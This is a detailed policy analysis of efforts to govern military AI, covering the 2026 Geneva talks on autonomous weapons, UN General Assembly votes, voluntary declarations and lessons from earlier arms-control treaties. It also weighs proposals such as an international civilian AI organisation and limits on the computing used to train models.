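| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Legal force undecided |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" disappears | Content undecided as well |

The conference ended just before five in the morning on 21 November with a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. The pro-treaty states had made concessions to win over Russia and the United States, and had less left to offer after each one. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said Moscow had given him no authority to agree to any negotiations. If that is true, no wording that kept "negotiate" could have succeeded that night, and the earlier concessions gained nothing from Russia.

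Diplomats who spoke to the Guardian accused one opponent, Russia, of deliberately wasting time, but thought the other, the United States, was looking for a statement that everyone could accept, according to RBC-Ukraine's summary. The Americans had asked for five years and for guidelines only, but accepted two years with the legal form left open.

Compared with earlier mandates, the result looks slightly better than campaigners made it sound. GGE on LAWS (2022) records that in 2021 the parties told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In 2023 the task became to work out elements of an instrument, and now it is to work out the instrument itself. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could see it less favourably. An "instrument" can be a treaty or just a guide to good practice. Governments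 will decide in two years whether it should be binding, according to Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, and any one of them can block a binding text.

### Whether existing law is enough

The United States argues that international humanitarian law already governs how armies fight, so only guidelines on applying it are needed. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reports that Russia, India and Turkey support this position, and that the United States formally approached at least six other countries to win their backing. Israel and Britain have long made similar arguments, and Britain did not join the Irish proposal.

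The argument has merit. The duty to aim only at military targets applies to every weapon, including ones nobody has invented yet, whereas a treaty written in 2027 could be out of date by 2032. A badly drafted treaty could also weaken the law it restates. For that reason, the chair in September preferred deleting a paragraph to changing "shall" to "should".

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, does not think the existing rules are enough. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that people who use an autonomous weapon will probably not know who or what it will strike, or when and where. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target, and the ICRC's lawyers doubt that software can recognise the signs of either. People also cannot hold a machine responsible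 for a violation.

The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are directed at people or behave unpredictably, and only restrict those that attack objects, according to Clubic's *La Russie bloque à Genève la voie à un traité*, which relays a Le Monde interview with a Red Cross lawyer. Warships have had automatic missile defences for decades, and the lawyer said these comply with the law because they operate far from civilians.

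If existing law already forbade everything a treaty would forbid, a binding restatement would add little burden for a law-abiding state. The fight over words as mild as "codify" suggests that governments disagree about what the law requires, or want to keep that question open. However, the Red Cross proposal goes further than existing law. An autonomous gun that fires only at enemy soldiers in a border zone with no civilians may well be lawful today, and a state that owns one has a good-faith reason to object to a ban on it. A state that says existing law is enough may therefore believe that the law already covers the danger, or may not want the law to cover more.

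China's position is less clear. *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks Collapse in Geneva* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), again summarising the Guardian, lists China with Ukraine and Iran among the states that supported a new protocol in November or were ready to. But in a 2022 paper for the CCW, China defined unacceptable weapons very narrowly, by features such as attacks that nobody can stop once they begin and software that keeps learning beyond what its makers expected. Few armies would want such a weapon, so banning it would place almost no limit on China. Supporting a protocol may also have carried little risk for China, because it could expect Russia and the United States to prevent a treaty.

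Reports conflict on the positions of France and Germany. Both were among the fifty states that backed the Irish proposal, yet RBC-Ukraine lists them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as preferring a non-binding agreement. Germany's foreign ministry told heise that it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol if everyone could agree on one, but didn't rule out supporting something else. A government with that position could have backed the proposal and still preferred a non-binding agreement.

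In the end, 95 of the 128 parties supported a treaty, by Clubic's count. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that technology is moving faster than diplomacy. Human Rights Watch adviser Bonnie Docherty pointed out that states have agreed treaties within 15 months.

### Why 163 votes are not near-global adoption

Resolutions on autonomous weapons pass easily in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. All 193 members sit on its First Committee, which votes on draft disarmament resolutions in the autumn. The full Assembly normally votes again in December.

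| Vote on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| Full Assembly, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| First Committee, 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| Full Assembly, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 25 abstained or did not vote |

The first row comes from the United Nations press service, the second from Human Rights Watch (2024), and the two for 2025 from Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) and the UN General Assembly's official record, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In the 2025 resolution, the Assembly asked the CCW's parties to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiations". The latest vote took place on 29 October 2026, presumably in the First Committee, and the full Assembly does not appear to have held its own vote by early December.

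The vote totals have hardly changed in three years, but some of the opponents have. In 2023, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against, China and Israel abstained, and the United States voted in favour. In October 2026, according to Clubic's summary of Le Monde, the five countries voting against were the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus.

Supporters can fairly say that 84% of the world's governments want negotiations, but each government has one vote regardless of its military strength. The United States, Russia and Israel all use partly autonomous weapons in their wars, so if the 163 wrote a treaty and the five stayed out, much of the practice it was meant to restrain would continue. It would still protect some civilians, but it would do much less to prevent escalation, because several of the most dangerous borders involve at least one of the five.

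General Assembly resolutions of this kind are also not binding, so a state can vote for one without agreeing to accept limits. The United States supported the 2023 resolution without wanting a treaty, and in 2026 Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey did not vote against, although all four were reported to oppose binding rules in Geneva three weeks later. Probably far fewer than 163 states would ratify a strict treaty.

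The United States made the same shift in votes on military AI more broadly. In 2025 the First Committee adopted a resolution from the Netherlands and South Korea by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, which had supported a similar text a year earlier, voted no, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In an explanation quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, the United States objected to "centralised control over a critical technology" and over US soldiers. The resolution's main practical effect was a three-day exchange of views in Geneva, so the American objection was mainly to where the process might lead.

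### Voluntary declarations

Governments that find treaties too rigid can sign political declarations, which are not legally binding and do not require consensus, so some governments can sign even if others refuse. The Netherlands and South Korea started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits on this basis.

| Summit | What the text asks | Endorsed by | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
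| The Hague, 2023 | Use military AI in line with international law, keep humans responsible, and write national policies | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Much the same in more detail, with human control over nuclear weapons use | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 20 principles, including clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing, training and some sharing of information on national oversight | 35, later 40 | No | No |

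The endorsement counts come from RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), except the first figure for A Coruña, which Waldersee reported on the day. Eighty-five states attended that summit, so fewer than half signed, even counting those that signed later.

Waldersee's sources gave two explanations for the decline. One was that quarrels between the United States and Europe made some countries hesitate to sign anything jointly. RSIS, a Singapore research institute, mentions fears at the time that the United States might annex Greenland. The other explanation came from Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, who said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, although these were voluntary too. The summit also took place months later than planned, and RSIS thinks states had lost momentum by then.

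These explanations are hard to separate with only three summits. The number of endorsements rose from the first text to the second, which was more detailed, so detail alone can't explain the later drop. The 2026 principles lost supporters even though they were mild. States need to share information about their oversight only "where consistent with national security", and they decide for themselves when it is. The text also left out three of the five main recommendations from the summit's own expert commission, including a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons.

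Some observers blamed the growth of parallel talks at the UN, but RSIS rejects this because the same two countries, the Netherlands and South Korea, sponsored the UN resolutions to bring the summits' ideas to more states. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said REAIM had reached "an inflection point" and that the two processes need to fit together (UNIDIR, 2026). The A Coruña summit ended without anyone announcing a fourth summit.

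The United States launched its own declaration at the Hague summit in 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Its endorsers make several promises, including to conduct legal reviews of new weapons, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems throughout their life, and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. An early version also included human control over nuclear weapons use, but the United States removed this before it gathered endorsements in November 2023. More than fifty states had joined by late 2024, but not China or Russia. Much of the declaration resembles the Pentagon's own rules, so the United States was asking others to adopt what it already did. Those promises are less secure now that the Trump administration has ordered a rewrite of the Pentagon's Directive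 3000.09.

### Agreement between two rivals

A year later the United States agreed to almost exactly that commitment with China. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, but they did not sign a treaty, arrange inspections, or define "control".

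The two states could agree so easily partly because neither gave up anything it seemed to want. A leader gains little by letting software launch nuclear missiles and risks everything, including their own authority. In the two-state game, this is the case in which each side holds back whatever the other does, so inspections are also less urgent. But the statement covers only the final decision, so a president could still have ten minutes to decide how to respond to an AI system's false report of incoming missiles.

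The same subject did much worse at the UN. In 2025 Mexico and other states proposed a resolution on keeping human control within the systems that govern nuclear weapons. The First Committee adopted it with 115 votes, but Transcend's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* reports that eight countries, including the United States, voted against it. RSIS says every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained when it passed. A new president could explain the American vote but not China's, since Xi was still in office. The wording is a better explanation, because "systems" covers far more than a decision and could include early warning. RSIS suggests that nuclear powers also don't want other countries setting conditions on their arsenals.

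The United States and China have since started a broader dialogue. After a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. RBC-Ukraine reports that during the Geneva conference the Americans said Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons at the Asia-Pacific summit that month, but the United States still refused a binding treaty. The dialogue does not appear to have produced any published limit on weapons so far.

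A channel for the United States and China to explain military AI incidents to each other could be useful, and it would not require either side to give up a weapon or admit an inspector. If a Chinese patrol drone fired on an American ship because of a software fault, a quick and credible explanation might prevent the United States from firing back. But each side would have to believe the other's explanation, and either could falsely blame software for a deliberate attack.

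### Whether smaller and narrower deals come easier

Other things being equal, a small group of states is more likely than a large one to agree on a text without objection. If each of 128 states independently had a 1% chance of objecting, there would be only about a 28% chance that none objected. With two states, the chance would be 98%.

The real objections in Geneva came mainly from Russia and the United States, and any smaller group that mattered militarily would have to include both. Excluding the other 126 parties would have removed most of the pressure for a treaty but left the main resistance in place. A small group makes agreement easier when its members want roughly the same thing, as with nuclear launch decisions, but it wouldn't have changed much on autonomous weapons because the two biggest objectors want to remain unrestricted.

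Narrow proposals have a better record, but it is difficult to tell whether they succeed because they are narrow or because they require little of states. The nuclear statement was narrow and also required almost nothing new. All the CCW's parties accepted the September definition, though it is quite broad, because it obliged nobody to do anything. A narrow rule that required armies to give something up, such as the Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons directed at people, would be a fairer test. States could attempt that within the new mandate, if the objectors allow it.

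A deal between two governments can also fail to cover wars where people are dying now. Clubic, citing a UN report, notes that drones have caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan's war this year. Humans still decide when those drones fire. If their operators switch to autonomous models, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not bind them, though it might affect what they can buy.

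## What earlier weapons bans show about near-universal adoption

Governments have agreed to give up weapons before, sometimes almost unanimously. The table compares five agreements. The one on blinding lasers, a protocol to the CCW, was adopted under the same consensus rule that has delayed the talks on autonomous weapons.

| Agreement | Parties now | Main holdouts | How anyone checks compliance | Largest known breach | Military value of what states gave up |
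|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 193 | Israel, Egypt, North Korea, South Sudan | Declarations and inspections | Syria's hidden stocks and attacks | Modest against troops with masks |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | About 189 | Israel, Egypt, Syria | No inspections | The Soviet programme | Disputed: Washington thought it low, Moscow apparently didn't |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | About 190 | India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea (which announced its exit in 2003) | Inspections of nuclear material | North Korea's bomb programme | Very high, but five states kept their weapons |
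| Protocol on blinding lasers (1995) | About 110 | Iran, North Korea, Egypt | Nothing | No confirmed use in war | Low |
| Ottawa landmine treaty (1997) | 162 | United States, Russia, China, India | Governments' own reports, and campaigners | Ukraine's use since the Russian invasion | Moderate, higher for a state that fears invasion by land |

TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* gives the chemical weapons treaty's membership as of November 2026, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) gives the landmine figure.

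The number of parties is a poor guide to how well a ban works. The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons has the fewest members and the best compliance record. Its membership is probably small because countries that never wanted such weapons see little point in ratifying. The Biological Weapons Convention has far more members, but one of them, the Soviet Union, ran the largest secret biological weapons programme in history.

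The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that states sometimes join a ban on a very valuable weapon. But it let the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep theirs in return for a vague promise to negotiate disarmament, so most members gave up only the option of building one. Many of them either couldn't have built a bomb or relied on a nuclear ally, and the treaty offered them help with nuclear power.

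### A ban by purpose that binds armies

The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts how chemicals are used, but unlike most AI laws, it binds armed forces and mostly spares civil industry. Article II defines toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and their types and quantities must fit the permitted purpose. Lawyers call this rule the *general purpose criterion*. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack. The treaty also lets police use tear gas on rioters, though it bans soldiers from using it as a method of warfare.

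A waterworks can store chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but an army that loads the same chlorine into bombs has made a chemical weapon. *What is a chemical weapon?*, a page on The Trench, a website about chemical and biological disarmament, points out that prohibition is the default. The ban therefore already covers a poison invented next year, and a purpose-based AI treaty could cover new software in the same way.

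The weakness is that a government can lie about why it holds a chemical. India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention's *Fundamental Provisions* explains that the test of types and quantities guards against this because it is objective. Suppose an army camp says it keeps chlorine to purify water. A thousand soldiers need perhaps 100 kilograms a year, so if inspectors find 50 tonnes, they can tell from the amount alone that it isn't all for water.

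Three lists of chemicals, called schedules, tell inspectors where to look:

- Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin and mustard gas, have few or no uses except as weapons. A country may hold at most one tonne in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks.
- Schedule 2 chemicals have some ordinary uses, usually in small amounts. One example is thiodiglycol, which manufacturers put in inks and which is also an ingredient of mustard gas.
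- Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, are weapons that industry also uses in bulk. A plant must declare its output if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year.

The schedules set reporting duties and do not limit the ban. Chlorine is on none of them, but using it to kill people is still a violation. Each government collects declarations from its companies and passes them to the OPCW, whose inspectors compare the records with the equipment and stocks at the plant. Any party can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another party's territory, including a military base, although the host may cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. No party is known to have made such a demand, so the treaty's strongest check is untested. Through routine work, however, inspectors had verified by July 2023 the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, which was everything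 that member states had admitted to owning.

Much of this could carry over to AI. A treaty could ban the use of software to attack people without human approval and still allow the farming cooperative to use its crop counter. But software has no counterpart to the 50 tonnes of chlorine, because an army can copy one recognition program onto any number of drones. The chemical treaty also bans munitions designed to release poison. A gas shell is fairly distinctive, but a drone's autonomous mode may be only a setting.

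### Syria and the limits of inspection

Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed about 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* reports that it joined under American and Russian pressure, to avoid airstrikes. It declared a stockpile and 27 production facilities, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all of them. But Bashar al-Assad's government kept some weapons. It used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine at Douma in 2018, according to Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*.

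Inspectors suspected the deception early. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists 26 problems that inspectors had raised with the declaration since 2014, seven of which Syria had resolved. Inspectors could show that Syria's figures were inconsistent, but not where the missing weapons were. In July 2020 the OPCW's governing council gave Syria 90 days to make a full disclosure. Syria did none of what the council asked, and in April 2021 the other members suspended some of its rights in the organisation. That was a mild penalty for killing civilians with nerve gas. American airstrikes after both attacks punished Syria more severely, but they weren't carried out under the treaty.

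The hidden weapons turned up only after Assad fell in December 2024 and a new government opened the country. The OPCW now suspects there are more than 100 undeclared sites, and in May 2026 its team found dozens of bombs and rockets at several of them. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August.

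Even so, the treaty removed most of a large arsenal during a civil war, though its inspectors were less successful at making a determined government give up the rest. An AI treaty would probably have the same problem. Because a hidden copy of a program doesn't leak or corrode, it would probably also be harder to find.

### The Soviet programme and a treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar purpose-based rule, banning germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has no inspection system, partly because the Soviet Union rejected inspections on its territory and partly because Western governments thought germ weapons had little military use. The United States had already renounced its germ weapons in 1969.

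The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 and became one of the three governments that keep its official records. Within about two years, Soviet leaders had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly developed medicines and vaccines. It worked with military laboratories on weapons based on anthrax, plague and smallpox. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, most of whom lived or worked downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The United States asked for an explanation, but the Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections. The United States could have complained formally to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

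Outsiders learned the scale of the programme after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. American and British experts visited some of the civilian sites in the early 1990s and saw equipment that was hard to explain as vaccine equipment. Russia never let them into its main military biological laboratories, so outsiders cannot be sure all the work stopped.

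The programme shows the risk of relying on insiders to reveal a secret AI project. A large staff makes a leak more likely, yet the programme's staff kept most of its secrets for about fifteen years. The Soviet Union was an unusually closed society, though, and a company whose engineers change jobs every two years would probably find secrecy harder to maintain.

Inspections might have exposed Biopreparat sooner, since its factories could produce far more than any vaccine programme needed. Governments later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The same conflict between transparency and security arose in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats while learning the secrets of its drug companies and biological defences.

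Comparing the Soviet case with the chemical treaty suggests that inspections affect whether states comply more than whether they join. The comparison is a little unfair, because Syria was a weak state under foreign pressure and the Soviet Union was a superpower, so chemical inspectors might also have achieved little in Sverdlovsk.

### A landmine ban made without the great powers

After the CCW's landmine talks produced only weak limits in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to write a full ban on antipersonnel mines outside the CCW. The final negotiations, in Oslo in September 1997, allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, so no single state could block the text. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, among other changes, and withdrew from the talks when the others refused. By the end of the year, 122 countries had signed the treaty.

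Members have since destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Human Rights Watch, which helped found the campaign for the ban. The treaty also seems to have influenced some countries that never joined. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, writes that the United States produced no new mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and paid for more mine clearance than anyone else. It is uncertain how much of this the treaty caused. Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense* notes that the United States broke a 32-year moratorium on exporting mines when it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. The moratorium therefore began in 1992, five years before the treaty, so public revulsion at mines may explain both the treaty and American restraint.

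That restraint was also easy to reverse. On 2 December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the previous administration's limits and let commanders decide where and when to use self-deactivating mines, which the treaty also bans.

By then, five members were leaving the treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) records that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania filed withdrawal notices on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. The withdrawals, the first in the treaty's history, each took effect six months after notice, the last on 20 February 2026. Together with Lebanon's accession, they reduced membership from 166 to 162.

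All five border Russia and cited the threat from it. In its notice, reprinted in the United Nations' *Poland* (2025), Poland complained of "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". Earlier, in the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025), the ministers had said they wanted "flexibility and freedom of choice". Estonia's minister said that the country had no plans to develop, stockpile or use the mines, Euronews (2025) reported, but Poland is moving to acquire almost 15 million, according to a campaign report quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*. That is more than a quarter of the number all the members together have destroyed.

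The war in Ukraine had made mines look more useful. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) describes how dense minefields helped Russia stop the Ukrainian offensive of 2023. But it covers mines in general, including anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty has never banned, so it doesn't show how much difference antipersonnel mines made. An article on ReliefWeb argues that the withdrawals are mostly a signal of resolve, and that the mines may hurt the countries' own citizens more than an invader. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty, which suggests that the Russian threat alone doesn't fully explain the withdrawals, though Norway's border with Russia is short and in the Arctic.

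The timing of the withdrawals also had a legal cause. A state that is at war when its six months' notice ends remains bound until the war is over. Ukraine therefore couldn't leave, and in July 2025 it announced that it would "suspend" the treaty instead, which the other members say the treaty doesn't allow. It still makes and uses mines, some of them dropped from drones. Delval and Rogers argue that the Baltic states, Finland and Poland left while they still lawfully could. So a clause meant to keep members bound during a war gave those that feared one a reason to leave early, and an AI treaty that copied it might face the same rush if a crisis were building.

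### Which conditions hold for AI

Five conditions seem to have helped these agreements: low military value, items that outsiders can easily recognise, stigma, inspection, and the support of the great powers. Stigma is arguably the only one present in all five cases, but it is the hardest to measure, and it didn't stop the Soviet Union or Syria.

Great-power support seems to matter less for attracting members than for covering the largest arsenals. The landmine treaty got 162 members without it, but does not cover the American, Russian and Chinese stockpiles. The laser protocol had that support because the Pentagon dropped its opposition in 1995. The protocol bans only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies kept their rangefinders and the lasers they use against sensors. This made the ban easier for them to accept than one based on what a device can do, which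 is the basis of the definition of autonomous weapons agreed in September 2026.

| Condition | Autonomous weapons | AI in nuclear command | Highly capable general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low military value | No, except perhaps for attacks on people | Yes for the launch decision, less so for early warning | No |
| Easy to recognise | No | No | The model no, large training sites yes for now |
| Stigma | Growing, but weak among the states that use them | Strong | Weak |
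| Inspection | Not yet workable | Very unlikely | Partly possible for large training runs |
| Great-power support | No | Partial | Talks only |

The landmine ban is the closest precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people. These weapons resemble landmines in that nobody chooses the particular victim, and revulsion at that could grow. But the withdrawals from the landmine ban show that states can change their minds about a weapon's military value when a threat grows. Jamming can cut a drone's link to its operator, so the more jamming an army faces, the more it will want drones that work without that link.

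Nuclear command is the most promising area for a near-universal restriction on AI, at least for the narrow rule Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024 that humans make the launch decision. As with the laser protocol, armies would give up little by following this rule, and it might hold without inspectors. They would give up more under a broader ban on AI in early warning, because software that detects an attack a few minutes sooner could be very valuable.

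Highly capable general AI most resembles nuclear technology, because both have high military value and large civilian benefits, and only a few states lead in either. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty worked partly because it let the states that already had nuclear weapons keep them while inspectors checked the others. A similar arrangement for AI would do little good if the main fear were losing control of a system in one of the leading countries.

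These comparisons rest on very few cases. Five conditions that can each be present or absent give 32 combinations, and five treaties can cover at most five of them. The conditions also overlap. Great powers tend to support a ban when they don't value the weapon or can keep their own, so it is hard to tell which condition leads to near-universal adoption.

All five are also agreements that governments succeeded in concluding. Attempts to limit bombers between the world wars and anti-satellite weapons in 1978 failed, although people feared both. Vaynman and Volpe included technologies without agreements in their study, and in their results, inspectors' ability to tell military from civilian uses mattered more than stigma, which is discouraging for AI.

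The known breaches also don't show how much cheating there has been, because a government that has cheated successfully and is still in power would not appear in the table. A defector revealed the full extent of the Soviet programme, and Syria's hidden bombs were discovered after its government fell. The nuclear inspectors have a better record. In 1992 they caught false statements in North Korea's declaration, but North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006.

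## Proposals for closing the gap

A country can narrow its own military exemption without waiting for a treaty, foreign inspectors or a rival's consent. Other proposals would regulate civilian AI worldwide, limit the training of powerful models, bind a group of willing states, or rely on rivals to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects. A government could pursue several of these at once.

### Narrowing the exemption at home

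The EU AI Act releases an exempt user from all its duties. A legislature could instead require a *proportionality test*, under which an agency must meet each duty unless it shows that an exemption from that duty is necessary for security and worth the loss of protection. An army buying a vision system for night-time footage could probably justify staying out of a public register. It probably could not justify skipping error tests, since it could keep the results secret.

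Ordinary regulators aren't allowed to read the files needed to judge these claims, but an independent reviewer with security clearance could. Britain has used such reviewers for surveillance since a 2016 statute, which requires both a minister and a senior judge to approve most interception warrants, except in emergencies. Reviewing military AI would be harder because a warrant has a defined target and expires within months, while a targeting program can change with every update. The reviewer would therefore need engineers as well as lawyers. A reviewer who hears only from the agency may also come to share its outlook.

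Legislators could also limit particular uses by statute. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz, two former officials, assess NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026. Vinh Nguyen, once the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, wants Congress to use defence and intelligence legislation to codify the Pentagon's revised rules on autonomous weapons and the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, and to fund independent evaluation. A president could then no longer replace those rules by memorandum. But Congress would be adopting rules that the Pentagon had written for itself, so it would first have to decide whether they were strict enough.

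Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose two bans. One would stop AI from making nuclear launch decisions, even under human supervision. They cite a 2023 US Senate bill as a starting point. The other would forbid "AI generals", systems that give orders to human soldiers, because these systems make confident mistakes and people tend to trust them too much. Neither ban would affect the Maven Smart System as long as an officer orders the strikes.

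Governments can also attach conditions to their money. The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint weapons research in the EU, is barred from funding lethal autonomous weapons that leave no possibility of meaningful human control over strikes on people. A member state can still build such a weapon with its own money. In the United States, NSPM-11 makes reliability and controllability part of the contract terms, but the agencies that buy the systems also test them. Congress could require an outside body with security clearance to test a system before the Pentagon spends money on fielding it. Suppliers would then have a financial reason to find faults early.

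A government that restrains only its own forces may give a rival an advantage, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers resist unilateral rules for this reason. The objection is weak against safeguards that also improve a weapon, such as testing it in unfamiliar terrain and re-checking old target data. It is much stronger against requiring a human to approve every strike, because approval takes time and the enemy's machines may attack without it.

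Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, worries instead about whether the executive would comply. He finds more continuity than change between Biden's memorandum and Trump's, but reports "mounting concerns" that parts of the administration might not feel bound by rules from Congress. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether a narrower exemption had changed anything. Schwab and colleagues left defence out of their survey of twenty jurisdictions partly because governments often don't publish their rules on military AI, so outsiders can't tell whether unpublished rules exist. A statute could require unclassified summaries of such rules, but it wouldn't bind other countries' militaries.

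### Starting with civilian AI

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, would leave armed forces out for now. They propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would set minimum safety standards for frontier models, check whether each country's regulators enforce them, and certify countries rather than companies. Members would ban imports of goods that incorporate AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to them.

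The model comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well countries oversee their airlines but leaves penalties to its members. The US regulator can bar airlines from the United States if their home country falls short, and China and the EU have related policies. Similarly, national regulators would deal directly with AI developers, so a country with a frontier developer would have less reason to fear that foreign inspectors would steal its secrets.

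A country could also lose its certificate if it failed to enforce the trade bans. Members would therefore need a collective effort to avoid enforcing the treaty, whereas they usually need one to enforce it. Not every country would have to join at the start. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could set up the organisation and let the trade bans draw in the rest.

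Trager and colleagues give three reasons for beginning with civilian AI:

- Companies lead the field. In 2022 US firms invested about $47 billion in AI, against about $3 billion from the US government.
- Countries were already debating domestic AI rules, so an international version looked feasible.
- Arms control is slow and often fails, and civil rules shouldn't have to wait for it.

They don't think military AI is safe. They call regulating it urgent and want governments to work on it in parallel. They also suspect that states behind the technological frontier have the strongest incentives to cut corners.

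The definition of civilian AI determines how much of the military gap the IAIO would leave open. Trager and colleagues define it as all AI except what is built "under the direct authority of the state" for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. By that definition, a commercial model is still civilian after an army buys it, so the standards would have covered Claude when the Pentagon put it into Maven. Elsewhere they say the distinction depends on the context in which people apply the technology. That reading would close much less of the gap, because the same model would be exempt as soon as an army used it.

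Critics could fairly object that a civil regime makes the military exemption permanent, and the history of aviation supports this objection. The 1944 convention that created ICAO has excluded military, customs and police aircraft for more than eighty years. It requires only that governments have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for those aircraft.

Trager and colleagues reply that civil rules influence military technology through shared suppliers, become a standard that people expect armies to meet, and give regulators practice with monitoring methods they could later use on armed forces. Shipping gives this argument some support. Although the main treaty on safety at sea exempts warships, NATO countries helped write a voluntary naval code modelled on it. But navies fear fire and flooding as much as merchant fleets do, and an army would have less reason to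 copy a civil rule that made it give up a useful weapon.

Import bans would also be harder to enforce than restrictions on landing rights. An aviation regulator knows which country an airline comes from, but a customs officer inspecting a water pump can't tell whether its designers used an uncertified AI model. The IAIO might have to focus on goods that contain AI software and on access to AI services, which would weaken the pressure on countries that sell neither.

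### Limiting training for everyone

A rule on training doesn't have to separate civilian uses from military ones, because it applies before there are any uses. The most detailed draft comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Under their agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would:

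- prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations,
- approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴,
- allow no more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities,
- stop research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the other limits impossible to check.

The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's frontier-AI law. It is also below the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two downloadable models from 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations, respectively. People could keep using existing models.

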